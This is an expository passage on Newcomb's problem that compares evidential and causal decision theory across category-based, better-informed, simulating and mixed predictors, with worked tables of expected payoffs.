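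Players also know things about themselves that the predictor doesn't. Neal's examples are having read Nozick's essay and getting a headache while deliberating. Suppose there are two equal categories, and the player has a private trait that she shares with 20% of people. If she again starts by treating all rates as equally likely, both her accuracies are about 0.562. Her choice is evidence of how people with her trait behave, but they make up only a fifth of her category, so they have little influence on its overall rate.

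| What the player knows, with R = 0.7 | r1 | r2 | r1 + r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her own category | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.400 |
| She is in one of two equal categories | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.400 |
| She is in the category of size 0.8 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 1.434 |
| She is in the category of size 0.2 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 1.262 |
| She has a private trait shared by 20% of people | 0.562 | 0.562 | 1.124 |
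| She is in the category of size 0.2 and has uneven expectations | 0.769 | 0.287 | 1.056 |

Neal says several of these cases are not strict Newcomb problems, because the player's figures differ from R. They still pass the evidential test, as does every other pair of figures in his tables. Even in the last row, one-boxing is worth $769,000 and two-boxing $714,000. But if the prize in the opaque box were less than about 18 times the visible sum, EDT would recommend two-boxing to the player in that row, while still recommending one-boxing to the others.

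The uniform starting beliefs also matter. Under them, the choices of people who share the private trait are no evidence of how anyone else chooses. If the trait were much rarer than 20%, the player's choice would give her almost no evidence about her category, and both accuracies would approach 0.5. A player who is convinced that she is unlike anybody else could therefore take both boxes under EDT without doubting the predictor's record.

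None of these calculations involves other predictors that might have existed. But a player who doesn't know the rates has to assign a probability to each of the many forecasting rules this predictor might be following. Knowing that R is 0.7 eliminates some of them, but she still has to weigh the rest.

### Cassandra's only question

In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) present Newcomb's problem as a game show. An oracle called Cassandra, whose predictions are correct 99% of the time, has interviewed two contestants. One, a single parent of three, takes only the opaque box, reasoning that most people who do so win the million, and she wins it. The other is a philosophy graduate student whose classmates have just scoffed at this choice. She takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. She tells the host that Cassandra had asked her only whether she was a graduate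 student in philosophy.

Neal replies that the student made the right choice, although the story is meant to make her look foolish, and that EDT would have recommended it. She knows which category Cassandra put her in, and she can tell from her classmates' reaction how people in that category choose. She can therefore work out, before she touches the opaque box, that it is empty and that one-boxing would leave her with nothing.

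Neal tries to repair the story by changing the student's background. Suppose she was a military intelligence officer until recently and has not yet heard what philosophers think about Newcomb's problem. If she considers herself a typical philosophy student, her choice is evidence of what the others would do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But she might think her previous career sets her apart. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students and still have no skill at predicting the few who used to work in intelligence.

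Viger and colleagues assume that Cassandra's success is no accident. They accept that a player should take both boxes if the record was just lucky guesses, or if she is a substitute for a friend who fell ill after Cassandra interviewed him. But they argue that an ordinary contestant's state of mind at the interview influences both the forecast and her eventual choice. A rational person's decision has to cohere with the rest of her psychology, so she cannot detach it from what Cassandra saw. They compare the decision to the follow-through of a golf swing. It comes after the ball has gone, but a golfer who intends to stop short will hit the ball badly.

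This argument requires Cassandra to notice signs of how each contestant will finally decide. Viger and colleagues claim that even a last-minute change of heart would leave telltale signs, but asking about someone's occupation cannot reveal whether she will change her mind. They also hold that a player who won the million by one-boxing would have found the box empty if she had taken both. In the small category of Neal's example, however, every box is full, so a member who took both boxes would have left with $1,001,000, unless choosing differently would somehow have put her in another category, which is hard to believe if the categories depend on height or birthplace. Their argument fits a predictor that closely follows each person's reasoning much better than it fits the one in their story.

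### When a general accuracy applies to the player

Both the former intelligence officer and the substitute contestant have to decide whose record to apply to themselves. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. A person belongs to many groups, and the predictor may be right more often about some groups than others.

Neal uses the philosopher Ellery Eells's distinction between Type-A beliefs, which are about a player picked at random, and Type-B beliefs, which are about the player who is deciding. Only Type-B beliefs are relevant to her decision. In the main example, a player who knows that her category's boxes are always full can believe that the forecast is right for 77% of players and still be certain that her own box is full.

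The philosopher Arif Ahmed stipulates that nobody facing Newcomb's problem has evidence that relevantly distinguishes them from everyone else who ever faces it. All players have some evidence that distinguishes them, so the condition depends on what counts as relevant, which Neal's calculations help to clarify. Knowing one's category is harmless if the player has no reason to associate it with either choice, or with a large or small share of the population. It becomes relevant when it helps her guess the forecast before she chooses. Under EDT, a player may therefore rely on a general accuracy figure if her choice would still be evidence about the forecast given everything else she knows. With the usual prizes, her choice only has to change the probability of a full box by more than one in a thousand.

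A player may know which way she is leaning, and Eells used this to argue that EDT and CDT agree in cases like these. Suppose a lesion causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. A smoker who notices the desire already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to that evidence. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, the tickle being the desire. In Newcomb's problem everyone wants the money and believes the same things about the rules, so players who choose differently must be using different decision rules, or applying them differently. Eells thought that a hidden cause could affect a rational person's beliefs and desires but not her decision rule, which would make her choice independent of the forecast. Neal objects that this works only if every player is perfectly rational, in which case they would all choose alike and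 there would be nothing to predict. He thinks the long dispute over Newcomb's problem suggests that many intelligent people persist in mistakes about decision theory for decades.

### Acts as symptoms

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the kind of decision theory that Newcomb's problem threatens, looks at how the player's beliefs change while she deliberates. In *Decision*, an undated book chapter, he starts from the statistician R. A. Fisher's hypothesis, proposed in the 1950s, that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. Jeffrey supposes that people with the bad version of the gene smoke with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For people with the good version, the figures are 0.5 and 0.01. If a smoker thinks there is a 30% chance that she has the bad version, her probability of cancer is 0.093 if she continues and 0.025 if she quits. But if she knew which version she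 had, the probability would be 0.2 or 0.01 whether or not she quit, because smoking is only a symptom of what Jeffrey calls a deep state.

He proposes a test for whether someone regards an act as a cause. If she does, the probability of the outcome given the act should not change as she becomes more or less likely to perform it. Fisher's smoker fails this test, because the thoughts that change her mind about whether she will smoke also change it about which gene she has. Only the probabilities given the gene stay fixed.

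Jeffrey models Newcomb's problem with an urn containing tickets marked "1" and "2" in unknown proportions. The player draws a ticket that determines her choice, and the predictor independently draws one that determines the forecast. If the player at first considers all proportions equally likely, drawing a "1" raises her probability that the predictor also drew a "1" to two-thirds. Her r1 + r2 is then 4/3, and EDT recommends one-boxing. As she deliberates, though, she may become increasingly sure that almost all the tickets are "2"s, and she will then learn less and less from her own ticket. Once she is about 99.9% sure that she will take both boxes, her choice changes her probability that the box is full by only one in a thousand, and beyond that point EDT also recommends taking both. The same happens if she becomes sure that nearly all the tickets are "1"s.

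Jeffrey concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a genuine decision problem. In his view, the player is "trying to discover how [her mind] is already made up". He adds that a story can easily contain too much information. Suppose a player believes that whichever choice she makes, the forecast has a 90% chance of matching it, and that whichever forecast was made, her choice has a 90% chance of matching it. Together, these figures imply that she is exactly 50% likely to one-box, and they cannot all stay fixed while she makes up her mind. The same figures are unproblematic as Type-A beliefs about a population.

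Jeffrey's conclusion is too strong for Neal's predictor. Even if 55% of the people in a category one-box, each member need not be committed to a gamble with those odds. Members can reconsider as often as they like, and the predictor still works as long as the category's overall rate stays stable. Jeffrey's model does show that a player can lose her evidential reason to one-box by learning about herself, without learning anything new about the predictor.

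Knab (2018), in *Three Problems in Formal Epistemology*, thinks the evidential reason never existed. Suppose a gene causes both heavy drinking and a high IQ. A man who dislikes alcohol reads about the correlation and forces himself to drink. His drinking is no evidence that he has the gene, because people who have it drink without needing to hear about the correlation. Knab then imagines a cash machine in the desert with $1,000 sticking out of it. People who happen to leave the money there discover that their bank had received a million dollars for them moments earlier. An evidential decision theorist who has watched this happen knows that she would otherwise have taken the $1,000, so she lacks whatever made the others leave it. Leaving it now would be no evidence of a million, so EDT recommends taking it.

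The argument is persuasive when the record comes from people who didn't know about the correlation. Neal's predictor, however, collects its rates from people who already believe it is accurate. Some of them presumably one-boxed for evidential reasons, and a player who reasons the same way belongs with them. Knab considers a predictor whose powers depend on being believed, and doubts that the case makes sense, since a player could make the claim true just by believing it. But Neal's predictor depends on what thousands of people believe, and one sceptic would make almost no difference to its accuracy.

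### Neal's case for taking both boxes

Neal accepts that his category predictor can give players a sound evidential argument for one-boxing, but he still thinks they should take both boxes. He reaches this conclusion by considering a simpler game in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. Suppose the players are the adults of Toronto. If most of them would one-box, every opaque box contains the million; otherwise they are all empty. Players know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. They consider these equally likely and think of themselves as typical.

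A player who one-boxes should then be 80% confident that most people in Toronto do the same, because 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. But all the boxes in Toronto have the same contents, so two-boxers there are certain to end up $1,000 richer than one-boxers. Neal points out that the question one-boxers like to ask two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?", therefore has no force in this game.

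An evidential decision theorist could answer by imagining the game played in many cities of the same size, half with 80% one-boxers and half with 20%. Across all the cities, one-boxers would average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. As in the table of categories, two-boxers do better within every city, but one-boxers do better overall. The evidential decision theorist would say that the player should go by the overall comparison because she doesn't know which kind of city she lives in, while Neal would say that her choice cannot move her to a different city.

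According to Neal, this causal point is easy to accept in the smoking case because it involves a single lesion, but the causes are much harder to picture with a realistic predictor. He describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet and the books they have read. The predictor might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and a player could only guess how any of these is connected with her choice. Neal suspects that this uncertainty leads some people into what Shafir and Tversky called quasi-magical thinking. He thinks that a player who learned all the connections would see that she should take both boxes, whatever the connections were, and that she should therefore take both even without knowing them.

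The philosopher John Pollock argued similarly about a predictor that relies on a gene. The player would take both boxes whichever variant of the gene a test revealed, so Pollock concluded that she should take both without the test and should not pay $500 for it. Ahmed replies, in a passage that Neal quotes, that the player faces different problems before and after the test. Her choice is a symptom of what is in the box before the test but not afterwards, so different choices can be rational at the two times. Assuming that this change matters only if it also alters her causal beliefs would beg the question against EDT.

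Ahmed's reply is consistent, but it leads to strange advice about whether to get information. In a smoking case where the lesion affects people's decision rules, Neal thinks EDT would seem to recommend paying to find out whether one has the lesion and then smoking whatever the answer, which he considers clearly irrational. In his two-category example, EDT's advice depends on what the player already believes about herself. If she gives herself a 20% chance of being in the small category, learning her category and then taking both boxes is worth about $312,000. One-boxing without learning it is worth $770,000, so EDT recommends refusing the information even if it is free. If she already treats her leaning towards one-boxing as evidence, she may think it 73.3% likely that she is in the small category. Learning her category and then taking both boxes is then worth about $771,000, which is more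 than she would expect from one-boxing without learning it. But if her leaning already gives her all the evidence her choice could provide, EDT also recommends taking both boxes without learning her category.

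## A predictor that knows more than the player or simulates the player

A player's choice gives her evidence about the forecast, and so about what is in the box, only if the predictor knew something relevant to her choice that she did not. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) measures this difference in knowledge and works out how large it must be for one-boxing to have the higher expected value.

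### Separating beliefs from decisions

Hoang divides the player into two systems. The epistemic system, Emma, forms beliefs by applying the laws of probability to her data, and the decision system, Dan, makes the choice. Emma can estimate what Dan will do, but she does not control him and may not understand him well. Large institutions are often in this position, and some hire outside auditors to find out how they make their own decisions.

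Hoang calls a decision counterfactually optimal if Emma's expected reward given that decision is at least as high as it is given any alternative. This is how EDT ranks acts, despite the word "counterfactual". Emma must give each option a probability above zero, because she cannot calculate what to expect given a decision she has ruled out.

Counterfactual optimality is a standard for judging decisions, but no decision system can guarantee a counterfactually optimal choice in every problem. Hoang proves this with a predictor that knows Emma's probabilities and hides a prize in a box that she thinks Dan is unlikely to choose. If there are two boxes and she is 70% sure that Dan will take the left one, the predictor puts the prize in the right-hand box, so she is 70% sure that he will choose wrongly. With n boxes, she always gives a mistake a probability of at least 1 − 1/n.

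### How much more the predictor must know

In Hoang's version of Newcomb's problem, Omega estimates the probability x that the player, Dan, will one-box. It then tosses a biased coin that puts the million in the box with probability x. Emma believes that Omega reasons as she does, started from the same prior, and has all her data and more. If she learned x, she would adopt it as her own estimate. Her probability p that Dan will one-box must therefore equal her expected value of x.

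Let σ² be the variance of x from Emma's point of view, which measures how far she expects Omega's estimate to differ from hers. The probability that the box is full is then

p + σ²/p if Dan one-boxes, and

p − σ²/(1 − p) if he two-boxes.

One-boxing raises the probability because Dan is more likely to one-box when x is high. The difference between the two probabilities is σ²/[p(1 − p)]. Hoang's Theorem 2 states that one-boxing is counterfactually optimal if and only if this difference is at least the visible prize divided by the prize in the opaque box. That ratio is 0.001 with the usual prizes.

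The difference also equals r1 + r2 − 1, so the theorem gives the same test as before, but Hoang's formula helps explain the test. The denominator, p(1 − p), is the variance of Dan's choice from Emma's point of view, and σ² is the part of that variance she expects Omega's extra data to account for. EDT recommends one-boxing if she expects those data to remove at least a thousandth of her uncertainty, measured as variance.

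In the table's examples, Emma thinks that Dan is equally likely to choose either way and that Omega is equally likely to have reached either of the estimates listed.

| Omega's possible estimates | Share of variance removed | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 only | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.49 or 0.51 | 0.0004 | $500,200 | $500,800 |
| 0.40 or 0.60 | 0.04 | $520,000 | $481,000 |
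| 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.64 | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.96 | $980,200 | $20,800 |

If Emma expects Omega to know no more than she does, σ² is zero and two-boxing is optimal. One-boxing becomes optimal once she expects Omega's estimate to differ from hers by about 1.6 percentage points, so Omega needs to know only slightly more than she does.

Hoang calls a predictor quasi-omniscient if Emma is sure that its estimate will be very close to 0 or 1. One-boxing is then optimal, provided that Omega's remaining uncertainty is much smaller than hers. Suppose Emma is 99.99% sure that Dan will one-box, and knows that Omega is at least 99.9% sure of one choice or the other. Omega may be just as confident as she is, in which case its filling the box gives her no new information, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

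If Emma has all Omega's data and more, she already knows x. EDT then recommends two-boxing unless the coin toss is correlated with Dan's decision, perhaps because a third party with still more data has biased it. Hoang thinks the most realistic case is one where Emma and Omega each know things the other doesn't. He expects the same general pattern to hold there but leaves the proof as an open problem.

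This gap matters because Omega fills the box before Emma has finished deliberating. By the time she chooses, she knows how her deliberation went, so Omega can have all her data only if it also predicted that deliberation.

The theorem also does not refute causal decision theorists, who assign the same probability, p, to the box being full whether the player takes one box or both, and so recommend two-boxing however much Omega knows. Hoang excludes the causal operators used in some versions of causal decision theory because they are not part of probability theory, but this does not show that a player should do without them.

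### One uncertain predictor or many possible ones

The variance σ² describes what one predictor might have found out. Emma takes Omega's method, prior and payment rule as given and is uncertain only about its data, so she does not need to know what other predictors might have existed. Hoang notes that quasi-omniscience depends on Emma's beliefs about Omega's data and is arguably not a basic property of Omega.

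But she could get the same number from a population of predictors. Suppose that 1% of predictors know exactly what Dan will do and 99% know only what Emma knows. If she might have met any of them, the expected share of variance removed is 0.01. This is ten times the threshold, so EDT recommends one-boxing, as it would if a single predictor were certain to remove 1% of the variance. As long as every predictor pays by the same rule, EDT's recommendation depends only on the choice's overall effect on the probability of a full box.

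To arrive at this number, Emma could take r1 and r2 directly from a record of past players. Without such a record, she has to judge what Omega might have learned about her. She may also have to consider which prior Omega started from. Hoang suggests giving a probability to each prior it might have. He conjectures that she would still prefer to one-box if Omega were sufficiently close to omniscient and she had given some probability to its actual prior.

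A predictor can have an advantage over the player in computing speed as well as in data. Hoang points out that even if Emma knew Dan's decision procedure and everything he will take into account, she might have to carry out the whole procedure herself to find out what he will decide. A predictor with a fast enough computer could do this before the player decides.

### Why near-perfect prediction may require simulation

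Neal thinks that a predictor would have to do something like this to reach an accuracy such as 0.9999. A predictor that sorts players into categories can improve by using more attributes. But once the attributes include details such as the strengths of connections between brain cells, every player is unique, so statistics about past players are little help. The predictor has to work out what this particular brain will do. It must also simulate the player's surroundings, since her choice might depend on whether her pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation.

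Scott Aaronson argues similarly in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). A player could base her choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend had an even number of letters. Aaronson therefore calls the prediction problem "you-complete", meaning that to solve it reliably, a predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of the player.

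Neal's example shows what a predictor would need to handle every possible way of choosing, but real players may be easier to predict. If all but one in 10,000 decided in some routine way, a cruder method might reach an accuracy of 0.9999 without simulating anyone. His claim therefore assumes that more than one player in 10,000 is hard to predict. That seems likely, but it does not follow from the accuracy figure alone.

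Such a simulation would be possible in principle if the world obeyed classical physics. Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy, because nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. But the brain processes behind a decision might not depend on such fine detail, and Neal guesses that a predictor could in principle simulate someone very like the player. For some players, however, he thinks the simulated person would have a significant chance of choosing differently. A computer program playing in an artificial environment would be much easier to copy exactly, but Neal regards the standard problem as one about human players.

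### How CDT comes to recommend one-boxing

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of how its states work together, whatever it is made of. If so, an accurate simulation of the player is conscious and has the same thoughts she does. While deliberating, the player cannot tell whether she is the real player or the simulation. If she is the simulation, the predictor has not yet filled the real box, and her choice will determine what goes into it.

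Aaronson, who considers himself a one-boxer, says the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him is that the player might be the simulation. Neal made this argument in 2006 in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He finds it strange that other writers, including Lewis, described prediction by simulation without noticing this possibility.

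The table gives the real player's winnings in each case. "You" are whichever copy is now deciding.

| | You are real; simulation one-boxed | You are real; simulation two-boxed | You are the simulation; real player will one-box | You are the simulation; real player will two-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
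| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Neither act is better in every column, so the dominance argument for two-boxing no longer applies. But if the other copy's choice is held fixed, the gain from one-boxing depends only on which copy is deciding. Let s be the player's probability that she is the simulation, and suppose she wants the real player to win as much as possible. CDT recommends one-boxing when

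s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000.

This holds when s exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The threshold is almost the same for Schmidtz and Wright's player, who suspects that a hidden mechanism links her choice to the box.

Neal sets s at one half because there are two copies and nothing distinguishes them. Under CDT, one-boxing is then worth $499,500 more than two-boxing, whatever the accuracy R. Under EDT, it is worth $999,000 × R more. When R is close to 1, this is about twice the CDT figure, because under EDT one copy's choice is also evidence that the other will choose the same.

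The argument depends on the simulation caring about the real player's money. The simulation presumably stops running once it has chosen, and can't spend anything. If it cared only about itself, the player should choose as if she were real, and CDT would again recommend two-boxing. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the simulation has the same thoughts as the real player and is never sure that it isn't her. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her exact present self would have no reason to care about her future.

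If s is one half, the simulation needs only slight concern for the real player: CDT recommends one-boxing as long as the simulation values a dollar for the real player at more than a tenth of a cent for itself.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the argument to less accurate predictors in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024). One of their predictors tosses a coin, then randomly decides whether to fill the box on heads and simulates the player on tails. It is right 75% of the time. There is one copy of the player after heads but two after tails, so it is controversial how she should divide her probabilities. The same question arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where an experimenter wakes someone once or twice depending on a coin toss.

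According to halfers, the player has learned nothing about the coin, so heads and tails remain equally likely and s is 1/4. Thirders give equal weight to each expected copy, so s is 1/3. CDT recommends one-boxing on both views because its expected payoff is higher, by $249,250 for halfers and about $332,667 for thirders.

The choice between the two views matters when the predictor rarely runs a simulation. If it runs one with probability t and otherwise fills the box at random, its accuracy is (1 + t)/2. For thirders, s is t/(1 + t), and CDT recommends one-boxing when t exceeds 0.001. The predictor's accuracy is then above 0.5005, the same threshold as EDT's in the ordinary problem. For halfers, s is t/2, and CDT recommends one-boxing when the accuracy exceeds about 0.501.

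A player who uses CDT therefore needs more than the predictor's success rate. She must also know, or at least have some opinion about, how it makes its forecasts and how many copies of her it creates. She needs to know how common other kinds of predictor are only if she is unsure which kind she faces.

### Objections to the functionalist premise

Someone who rejects functionalism might doubt that a computer could reproduce a person's thoughts in detail. Neal says that prediction would then have to use methods like his categories, and he would take both boxes. Or detailed simulation might be possible but produce only what philosophers call a "zombie", which behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A conscious player could then conclude that she is not the simulation. Neal would take both boxes in this case too, although he doesn't argue for this in detail.

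But an accurate zombie would go through the same steps. It would report that it was conscious, conclude that it was real and take both boxes, and the predictor would leave the real box empty. So the player cannot use the argument alone to show that she is real. She must rely on having experiences, and functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether a functional duplicate could lack them.

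A player who doubts functionalism may still have to one-box under CDT. Suppose she gives functionalism probability f and knows that the predictor has run one simulation. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the player or the simulation if functionalism is true, her probability s of being the simulation is f/2. One-boxing is then better if f exceeds about 0.002, or 0.2%. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a probability that nobody knows how to estimate precisely, and equally remote possibilities that favour two-boxing could cancel the advantage of one-boxing.

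Neal also asks whether two computers running the same program in identical artificial environments would produce two conscious beings or only one. If there is only one, the player cannot sensibly ask which copy she is, and the calculation with s no longer describes her situation. He raises this only for artificial players, because he expects simulations of humans to be slightly inaccurate.

Cooper and colleagues consider going further than Neal. They suggest that if a player believes something will act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself, even if the predictor ran no literal simulation. This requires much more than ordinary functionalism, because a correct forecast written on a card matches the player's choice but reproduces none of the thinking that led to it.

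Even if functionalism is true, someone might object that the game is no longer Newcomb's problem, since the player's choice may now influence the contents of the box. Neal accepts this as a possible reading, and would then say that Newcomb's problem with near-perfect prediction is impossible. Either way, he thinks the intuitive appeal of one-boxing against an almost infallible predictor does not support EDT, because one-boxing is also the right choice under CDT when the predictor is a simulator.

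### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run several and follow the majority. Neal works through a case with three simulations, in which the real player and her three simulated copies each one-box with probability p. The probability that at least two of the simulations one-box is then 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The real player's expected winnings are highest, at $1,000,000.08, when p is about 0.99983. Randomizing earns her eight cents more on average than always one-boxing, because she occasionally takes the extra $1,000 and two of the three simulations hardly ever two-box together.

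Each copy can reach the same answer from its own point of view. A player has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case one-boxing costs her $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being one of the simulations, in which case her choice matters only if the other two disagree. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000.

At Neal's value of p this is zero, so a player has no reason to regret whichever choice her randomizing produces.

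The simple threshold for s fails here. The player is 75% likely to be a simulation, far above the threshold of 0.001, but CDT still recommends taking both boxes if she is certain that the other copies will one-box, because her own choice then cannot change the majority.

The same is true if she is certain that they will all two-box. The expected gain from one-boxing is then −$250, so she has no causal reason to do anything else, and the real player leaves with $1,000. Cooper and colleagues call always two-boxing ratifiable, meaning that someone who expects to follow the policy has no reason to depart from it. Neal's policy is also ratifiable, and it is worth about a thousand times as much. An evidential decision theorist who treats her own value of p as evidence of the other copies' values would choose Neal's policy, because she compares what happens when all of them use the same value.

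Cooper and colleagues find the same problem in a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best policy, but the worst policy, cooperating with probability 0.36, is also ratifiable. They prove quite generally that CDT permits the policy that looks best in advance if the player has suitable beliefs about which copy she is. CDT may also permit bad policies, so what a causal decision theorist does may depend on what she expects herself to do as well as on how the predictor works.

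Their proofs require the predictor's behaviour to change smoothly as the player changes her probabilities. A predictor that reads the probabilities directly, instead of watching what simulated players do, could follow a rule with sudden jumps.

### Players who toss a coin

The LessWrong post *How to formalize predictors* asks what the predictor learns about a player who decides by tossing a coin. The predictor could learn only that she is 50% likely to one-box. It could draw an independent sample, as if it had watched a copy of her toss a different coin. Or it could foresee how her own coin will land.

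Suppose the player one-boxes with probability p and wants the policy with the highest expected winnings, judged before the predictor examines her. If the predictor foresees the actual result, she gets $1,000,000 when she one-boxes and $1,000 when she two-boxes. Her expected winnings are

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,

which is highest when p is 1. With a fair coin they are $500,500.

An independent sample gives the same formula, because the box is full with probability p and she takes the visible $1,000 with probability 1 − p. The best policy is again to one-box for certain. But with a fair coin, the forecast and the choice now agree only half the time, and the player may leave with nothing or with $1,001,000. She is also tempted to ignore the coin when it lands on one-boxing, because taking both boxes would earn her another $1,000 and the toss is no evidence about the contents. If the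 predictor instead foresaw her actual choice, then under EDT she should one-box however the coin landed.

If the predictor learns the odds, the best policy depends on how it converts them into a payment. The ordinary story doesn't specify this.

| What the predictor learns | When it fills the box | Best probability of one-boxing | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual result | The player will one-box | 1 | $1,000,000 |
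| One independent sample | The sample one-boxes | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Three independent samples | At least two one-box | 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 |
| The odds | One-boxing has a probability of at least 1/2 | 1/2 | $1,000,500 |
| The odds | One-boxing has a probability above 1/2 | None: the closer to 1/2 from above, the better | Just under $1,000,500 |
| The odds | Two-boxing is not certain | None: the closer to 0, the better | Just under $1,001,000 |
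| The odds | One-boxing is certain (Nozick's rule) | 1 | $1,000,000 |

In two of these cases the player has no best policy, because whatever probability she picks, another would earn her slightly more. The post prefers independent samples partly for this reason, and partly because the predictor can then be left out of the analysis, leaving a single player who makes the same decision more than once without remembering it. The post rejects foresight of the actual result because the predictor would have to predict every source of randomness the player might use, as well as her thinking.

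A reply to the post questions whether these are good reasons. A decision theory could still rank the available policies when none of them is best, and a problem can be legitimate even if it is awkward to write down. Another comment points out that a predictor could learn the odds approximately by drawing many samples, which changes the best policy. If the predictor follows the majority of 1,001 samples, the player should one-box with a probability of about 0.57, which earns her about $426 more on average than always one-boxing.

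Calling the predictor perfect leaves open which of the three specifications applies. A predictor might know everything about the player's mind and still be right only half the time, if the player chooses by tossing a coin whose result depends on quantum randomness. If "perfect" means never wrong, the predictor must also foresee how the coin lands, or the story must exclude players who toss one. The three specifications agree only about players who are certain to choose one way.

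The kind of randomness also matters. A player might decide to one-box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. The result seems random to her until she does the sum, but an accurate simulation of her would get the same answer. To predict an ordinary coin toss, the predictor would also have to simulate her hand and the air in the room. One reader of the post concludes that anyone who describes a player as predictable should specify which kind of predictability they mean, and says he will usually work through all three kinds to see whether the answer changes.

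## A predictor drawn from a mixed group

A player may know how each kind of predictor works but not which kind filled her box. She then has to divide her probability among several kinds, even though she faces only one predictor. How much this affects her choice depends on how the kinds differ, as three constructed examples with the usual prizes illustrate.

### Predictors of different accuracy

In the first example, half the predictors are right 99% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and the other half are right 50% of the time. All of them pay by the standard rule. A coin toss decides which kind the player gets, so her choice is no evidence about it. Whichever way she chooses, the probability that the forecast was correct is

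0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745.

Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $745,000 and two-boxing $256,000, the same as if she faced a single predictor with R = 0.745. A group in which 49% of predictors were infallible and the rest guessed would give the same values. This holds whatever her attitude to risk, because the opaque box is either full or empty and the mean accuracy fixes the probability of each.

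She doesn't need to know the mixture precisely. If a share w of the predictors are 99% accurate and the rest guess, the mean accuracy is 0.5 + 0.49w. When w is above about one in 980, the mean exceeds 0.5005 and EDT recommends one-boxing. Only predictors that are usually wrong could lower the mean enough to change that recommendation. If half the predictors were right 99% of the time and half 1%, the mean would be 0.5 and EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

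Finding out which predictor she has would also be worth little in the original example. If she learned that it was guessing, she would take both boxes and gain $1,000. She would learn this half the time, so the information is worth $500 on average.

The mean accuracy is enough only for a single game, so it matters here that Neal's definition of the problem rules out repeated play. If the player met the same predictor twice, a correct forecast in the first game would raise her probability that it was the accurate kind from 50% to about 66%. She would then expect its next forecast to be right with probability 0.826. If she had known from the start that her predictor's accuracy was 0.745, her estimate for the second game would have stayed at 0.745.

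The calculation also assumes that the choice is no evidence about which predictor the player has. If 80% of one-boxers but only 20% of two-boxers meet an accurate predictor, then r1 is 0.892 and r2 is 0.598, rather than both being 0.745. EDT still recommends one-boxing, and would however players were matched with these predictors. Because half of all players meet an accurate predictor, at least half of the one-boxers or at least half of the two-boxers must meet one, which keeps r1 + r2 at 1.245 or more.

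### Predictors that reverse the payment rule

In the second constructed example, all the predictors are equally accurate, but some put the million in the box if they forecast two-boxing. Let p be the probability that the player's predictor follows the standard rule, and suppose again that her choice is no evidence about this. The probability that the box is full is

pR + (1 − p)(1 − R) if she one-boxes, and

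p(1 − R) + (1 − p)R if she two-boxes.

Subtracting the second from the first gives (2p − 1)(2R − 1). Under EDT, the advantage of one-boxing is therefore

(2p − 1)(2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

At R = 0.9 this is positive only if p exceeds 0.500625.

| Probability of the standard rule, with R = 0.9 | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.6 | $580,000 | $421,000 |
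| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.4 | $420,000 | $581,000 |
| 0 | $100,000 | $901,000 |

A predictor that reverses the rule and is right 90% of the time pays out like one that follows the rule and is right 10% of the time. A single accuracy figure can therefore still describe the group, but it may be close to 0.5 however skilled the predictors are. If they were all infallible and half of them reversed the rule, one-boxing would pay $500,000 on average and two-boxing $501,000. Raising R from 0.6 to 1 lowers the threshold for p only from 0.5025 to 0.5005.

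This is a much stricter requirement than the one for honesty, where one chance in 800 was enough. To compare the two, let n be the probability that the predictor reverses the rule, and suppose that any predictor that follows neither rule ignores the player. EDT then recommends one-boxing if

(p − n)(2R − 1) > 0.001.

At R = 0.9, p must exceed n by at least 0.00125. If n is zero, p must be at least the same one in 800. Under EDT, a player should therefore take one box even if she thinks the predictor very likely ignores her, as long as she thinks it is slightly more likely to reward one-boxers than two-boxers. If she has no reason to think either more likely, she should take both boxes.

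Knowing the payment rule removes this dependence. Neal's players believe they know everything about the set-up except the forecast, so for them p is 1, and the expected payoff from one-boxing is $799,000 higher than from two-boxing when R is 0.9. Under EDT, the number of other predictors that reverse the rule doesn't affect their choice, although a policy chosen from an earlier prior might have to allow for predictors they never meet.

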